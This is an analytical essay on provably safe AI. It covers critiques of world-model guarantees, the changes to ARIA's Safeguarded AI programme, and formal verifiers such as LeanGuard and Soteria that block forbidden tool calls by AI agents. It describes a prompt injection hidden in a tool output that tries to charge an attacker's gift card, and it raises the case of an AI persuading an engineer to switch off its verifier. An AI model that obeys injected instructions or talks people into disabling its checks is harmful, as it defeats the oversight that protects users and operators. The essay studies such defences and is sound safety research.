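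They also argue for optimism on the grounds that the AI systems people fear most are supposed to carry out complicated plans reliably, which would require a world predictable enough to model. This doesn't quite follow, because an attacker needs to predict only one route to success, while a verifier has to bound the risk from every route. The attacker's model may also be stored in a neural network's weights, where nobody can audit it.

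### Harm, measurements and moved difficulties

Dalrymple and colleagues acknowledge that harm is as hard to define for an AI that gives advice as it is for one that orders medicines. If we use a measurable substitute for harm, a capable system may find ways to satisfy the measure and still cause harm.

Their defenders reply that most applications don't need a general definition. An engineer can list the states that a machine must never enter, such as an overheated reactor, and specify separately what it should achieve. AI systems can search for surprising consequences of a draft specification before anyone relies on it. Since the specification is public, outsiders can also dispute it, which is harder when a company has trained its values into a network. These replies are persuasive for a reactor, but they don't help with an assistant that advises people about their marriages, because nobody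 can list the states it should avoid.

Dickson also objected that a proof about the physical world needs complete data about the starting conditions, which nobody can collect. Only exact predictions need complete data. If the robot's distance sensor may be wrong by 0.2 metres, the verifier uses a distance to the person that is 0.2 metres shorter, 4.3 metres, and the top speed in the second row drops from 2.83 to 2.76 m/s.

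The objection is stronger where small errors grow. If an error doubles every day, it is about a thousand times as large after ten days, and the bounds soon become too wide to be useful. Dickson concluded that guarantees would cover short periods at best. His opponents accept that he may be right, but reply that a short guarantee is enough if the verifier can renew it and a backup can take over when the verifier can't. The robot needs a guarantee of only a few seconds, because it can always brake. But an AI has no comparable way to stop the effects of releasing an organism or publishing a secret.

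Hatfield-Dodds's general complaint is that proving an AI safe in a world model leaves the problem unsolved. In his view, whoever writes the proof has "just moved it around a bit", because they must now convince others that the model matches reality. He would rather spend the time working out directly what could go wrong.

Defenders answer that every method of making AI safe depends on assumptions about the world, and that a world model at least makes them explicit. Moving the problem from the AI to the world model is worth the effort when the model is easier to check. In the warehouse it clearly is, because a safety inspector can test whether the brakes always manage 1 m/s², but no inspector can interpret a network's weights. A second AI system may also reuse the model without repeating the work. A model of how an email affects its readers would be as hard to inspect as the AI that wrote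 the email, so nothing would be gained.

Dickson also asked how anyone could know that the machine in front of them is the one the proof describes. Cryptographic signatures and tamper-resistant chips can help, but people then have to trust the chips. He expected AI to help with proofs long before it helped with models and specifications, and the results of 2026 partly support him. AI systems now write proofs millions of lines long, but people still check the specifications by hand, and nobody has produced a comparable model of anything biological.

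### What ARIA has built

The Advanced Research and Invention Agency (ARIA), a British government funder, has put £59 million into this approach, according to ARIA's *Safeguarded AI*. David Dalrymple designed the programme, which began in mid-2024 and will run until the end of 2027. Ammann, his co-author on the 2024 paper, has since taken over as director.

The original plan was to show that AI could manage things like electricity grids and clinical trials under mathematical guarantees. ARIA hoped that this would persuade governments and companies to deploy powerful AI only behind a "gatekeeper", a verifier that approves each output before it takes effect. Most of that plan has changed:

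- In late 2025 ARIA cancelled an £18 million project to train specialised AI systems for the work. In ARIA's *AI progress and a Safeguarded AI pivot* (2025), Dalrymple explains that ordinary frontier models would soon have most of the abilities he needed.
- ARIA then dropped the second round of funding for grids, supply chains and other physical systems. It had hoped to offer gatekeepers as an alternative to open access, but companies had already made powerful models available to everyone.
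- In May 2026 Ammann wrote that timely international agreement on gatekeepers had become less likely. The programme now aims to make society more resilient, starting with cybersecurity.

The remaining work consists of tools that AI systems and people can use to write world models, specifications and certificates, and projects that use those tools. ARIA's *Funded projects* lists teams working on the mathematics, some of which have finished. These teams want one language that can describe continuous motion, chance, unknown behaviour and neural networks together. A team working on drug supply chains interviewed more than 80 professionals, built mathematical models of the processes and is now developing products with companies. ARIA hasn't yet reported a certified AI system in charge of a grid or a supply chain.

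The current call for proposals in ARIA's *Safeguarded AI* is for security software with machine-checked proofs. Teams will work in eight-week cycles, and a partner will attack each finished system. An earlier American military programme is a good precedent. Its verified components, such as the seL4 microkernel, withstood sustained attacks by professional hackers, including attacks on a crewed helicopter.

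ARIA moved the programme towards software because AI advanced faster than it had expected. In software, the world model consists of a processor and an attacker, and proofs were already working. As a result of the move, guarantees for physical systems haven't been tested. The claim that this method suits grids and supply chains is plausible, but for now it rests more on argument than on results.

### Limits on what software agents may do

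Software agents offer a similar advantage because they act only through tool calls, which are requests to run a program that, say, looks up an order or issues a refund. A verifier that sees every call can therefore stop any that break a rule. *VeriGuard* (2025) describes an early system of this kind, in which a language model writes a program to enforce a security policy. Formal verification shows that the program obeys its stated constraints, and the program then intercepts the agent's actions.

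Sankar, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *LEANGUARD*, write the policy itself in Lean. Their system, LeanGuard, allows a call only if all of these conditions hold:

- some rule permits this kind of call
- every requirement that applies to it is met
- no prohibition applies to it
- none of the information needed to decide is missing or malformed

The rules can refer to past events, so a policy can require that the customer has confirmed this exact exchange, or that the agent has changed an order at most once. LeanGuard takes its facts from the shop's database and a record of earlier events, never from what the AI model writes. In one example, a tool's output contains a hidden instruction to charge the price difference to an attacker's gift card. LeanGuard blocks the agent's call because the card isn't on the customer's account and the customer hasn't agreed.

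Sankar and colleagues proved in Lean that whenever LeanGuard allows a call, the policy permits it. The agent therefore can't do anything the policy forbids, provided the database is accurate and every important call goes through LeanGuard. On a customer service benchmark, five small AI models without LeanGuard made at least 33 forbidden calls that changed something. With LeanGuard they made none, as the theorem implies. When the agents received an explanation of each refusal, they succeeded at 70.9% of the tasks, compared with 72.7% without LeanGuard, a difference that wasn't statistically significant.

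The Lean policy left out some of the benchmark's written rules. To check for violations of the whole written policy, the largest of the five models judged all the transcripts, including its own. It found violations in 9.7% of conversations without LeanGuard and 6.5% with it. The judge makes mistakes, but the remaining violations suggest how much of an ordinary company policy is hard to turn into checks on tool calls.

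Like the slow robot, the agents in a second benchmark were safe mainly because they could do little. Attackers tried to talk them into harmful actions, and LeanGuard cut the attackers' success rate from 57.9% to 5.9%. But the agents' success rate on legitimate tasks also fell, from 53.1% to 12.5%, because they had permission only to read data and most of those tasks involved changing something. Performance held up in the telecom tasks, which required no changes.

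Blocking bad calls one at a time can also leave an agent stuck halfway through a job. It might cancel a customer's old booking and then find that it isn't allowed to make the new one. *Soteria* (He, Desai and colleagues, 2026) has the agent write out its whole plan first, and a verifier checks every path through it. In one example, a plan to cancel a flight looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. The airline's policy also requires a check that the passenger hasn't already flown part of the trip. The verifier detects that this check is missing and rejects the plan before the agent runs any of it.

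A monitor still checks each call in case the agent departs from its plan. On 207 tasks, agents using Soteria never broke the formal rules, while the best alternative complied 93% of the time. They also completed 1.7 times as many tasks on average as agents with the best rival safeguards. This suggests that proof can make an agent more useful when it comes early enough to guide the agent.

All these systems depend on somebody writing the right rules. *NOMOS* (2026) warns that a mechanical verifier will enforce a faulty policy exactly as written, so NOMOS checks the extracted rules for defects before using them. In *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code*, Mondl, Maisel and Brock (2026) used language models to translate written policies into formal ones. On a medical benchmark, the formal versions covered substantially more of the original rules than earlier hand-written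 versions.

One can also prove properties of the policy. *Tether* (2026) shows that no sequence of permitted actions, however long, leads to a forbidden state, such as one in which secret data has reached the agent. This matters because steps that each look harmless can together cause a leak. As with the robot's margin, the argument is that the starting state is safe and no permitted action leads from a safe state to an unsafe one.

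### Bounded domains and open-ended conduct

*In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* says that the method suits electricity grids, supply chains and research processes, but probably won't produce safe chatbots. Grids suit it because people understand the physics and can put limits on what they don't know. Suppose a power line can carry 100 megawatts, demand will use between 70 and 85 of them, and the failure of a neighbouring line could add another 10. A verifier can then let an AI send up to 5 more megawatts down the line, whatever the AI's reasons. The table compares grids with other things an AI might control.

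| What the AI controls | What the world model must describe | What a proof can rule out | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|---|
| Files on a computer | The operating system's permissions | Opening a file outside one folder | Misuse of the files it may open |
| A shop's refunds | The order database | A refund to a stranger's account | Misleading answers to customers |
| A power line | Physical laws, and ranges for demand and faults | An overload within those ranges | Events outside the ranges |
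| A DNA synthesiser | The machine and the approved list | Making an unlisted sequence | Harm from a listed sequence |
| Advice to the public | How readers will react | Very little | Nearly everything |

Critics have complained that advocates switch between these rows, citing grids when asked whether guarantees are feasible and AI systems that could deceive or overpower people when asked why guarantees matter. The complaint is fair for some of the rhetoric, particularly in 2023. But the guarantees in the first four rows also protect people from dangerous AI. An AI trying to cause a blackout would still have to get past the grid's verifier, regardless of what it has told people.

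That reply works only if the AI can't bypass the verifier, for instance by persuading an engineer to switch it off. It also requires many owners of dangerous equipment to install verifiers, including those who don't think they have an AI. Hatfield-Dodds observed that anyone can turn an AI that only answers questions into an agent by asking it for the best next action and feeding the answer to a robot. Omohundro agrees that the conversion is easy, so he wants the checks on the robots and other machines themselves.

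Designers of agents face the same choice on a small scale when they decide which tools to provide. About 13% of the calls that LeanGuard blocked during attacks used tools whose effects it couldn't model, such as a general command line, which can run any program on the computer. A designer who wants the guarantee has to replace the command line with narrower tools, and the agent can then do only what those tools allow.
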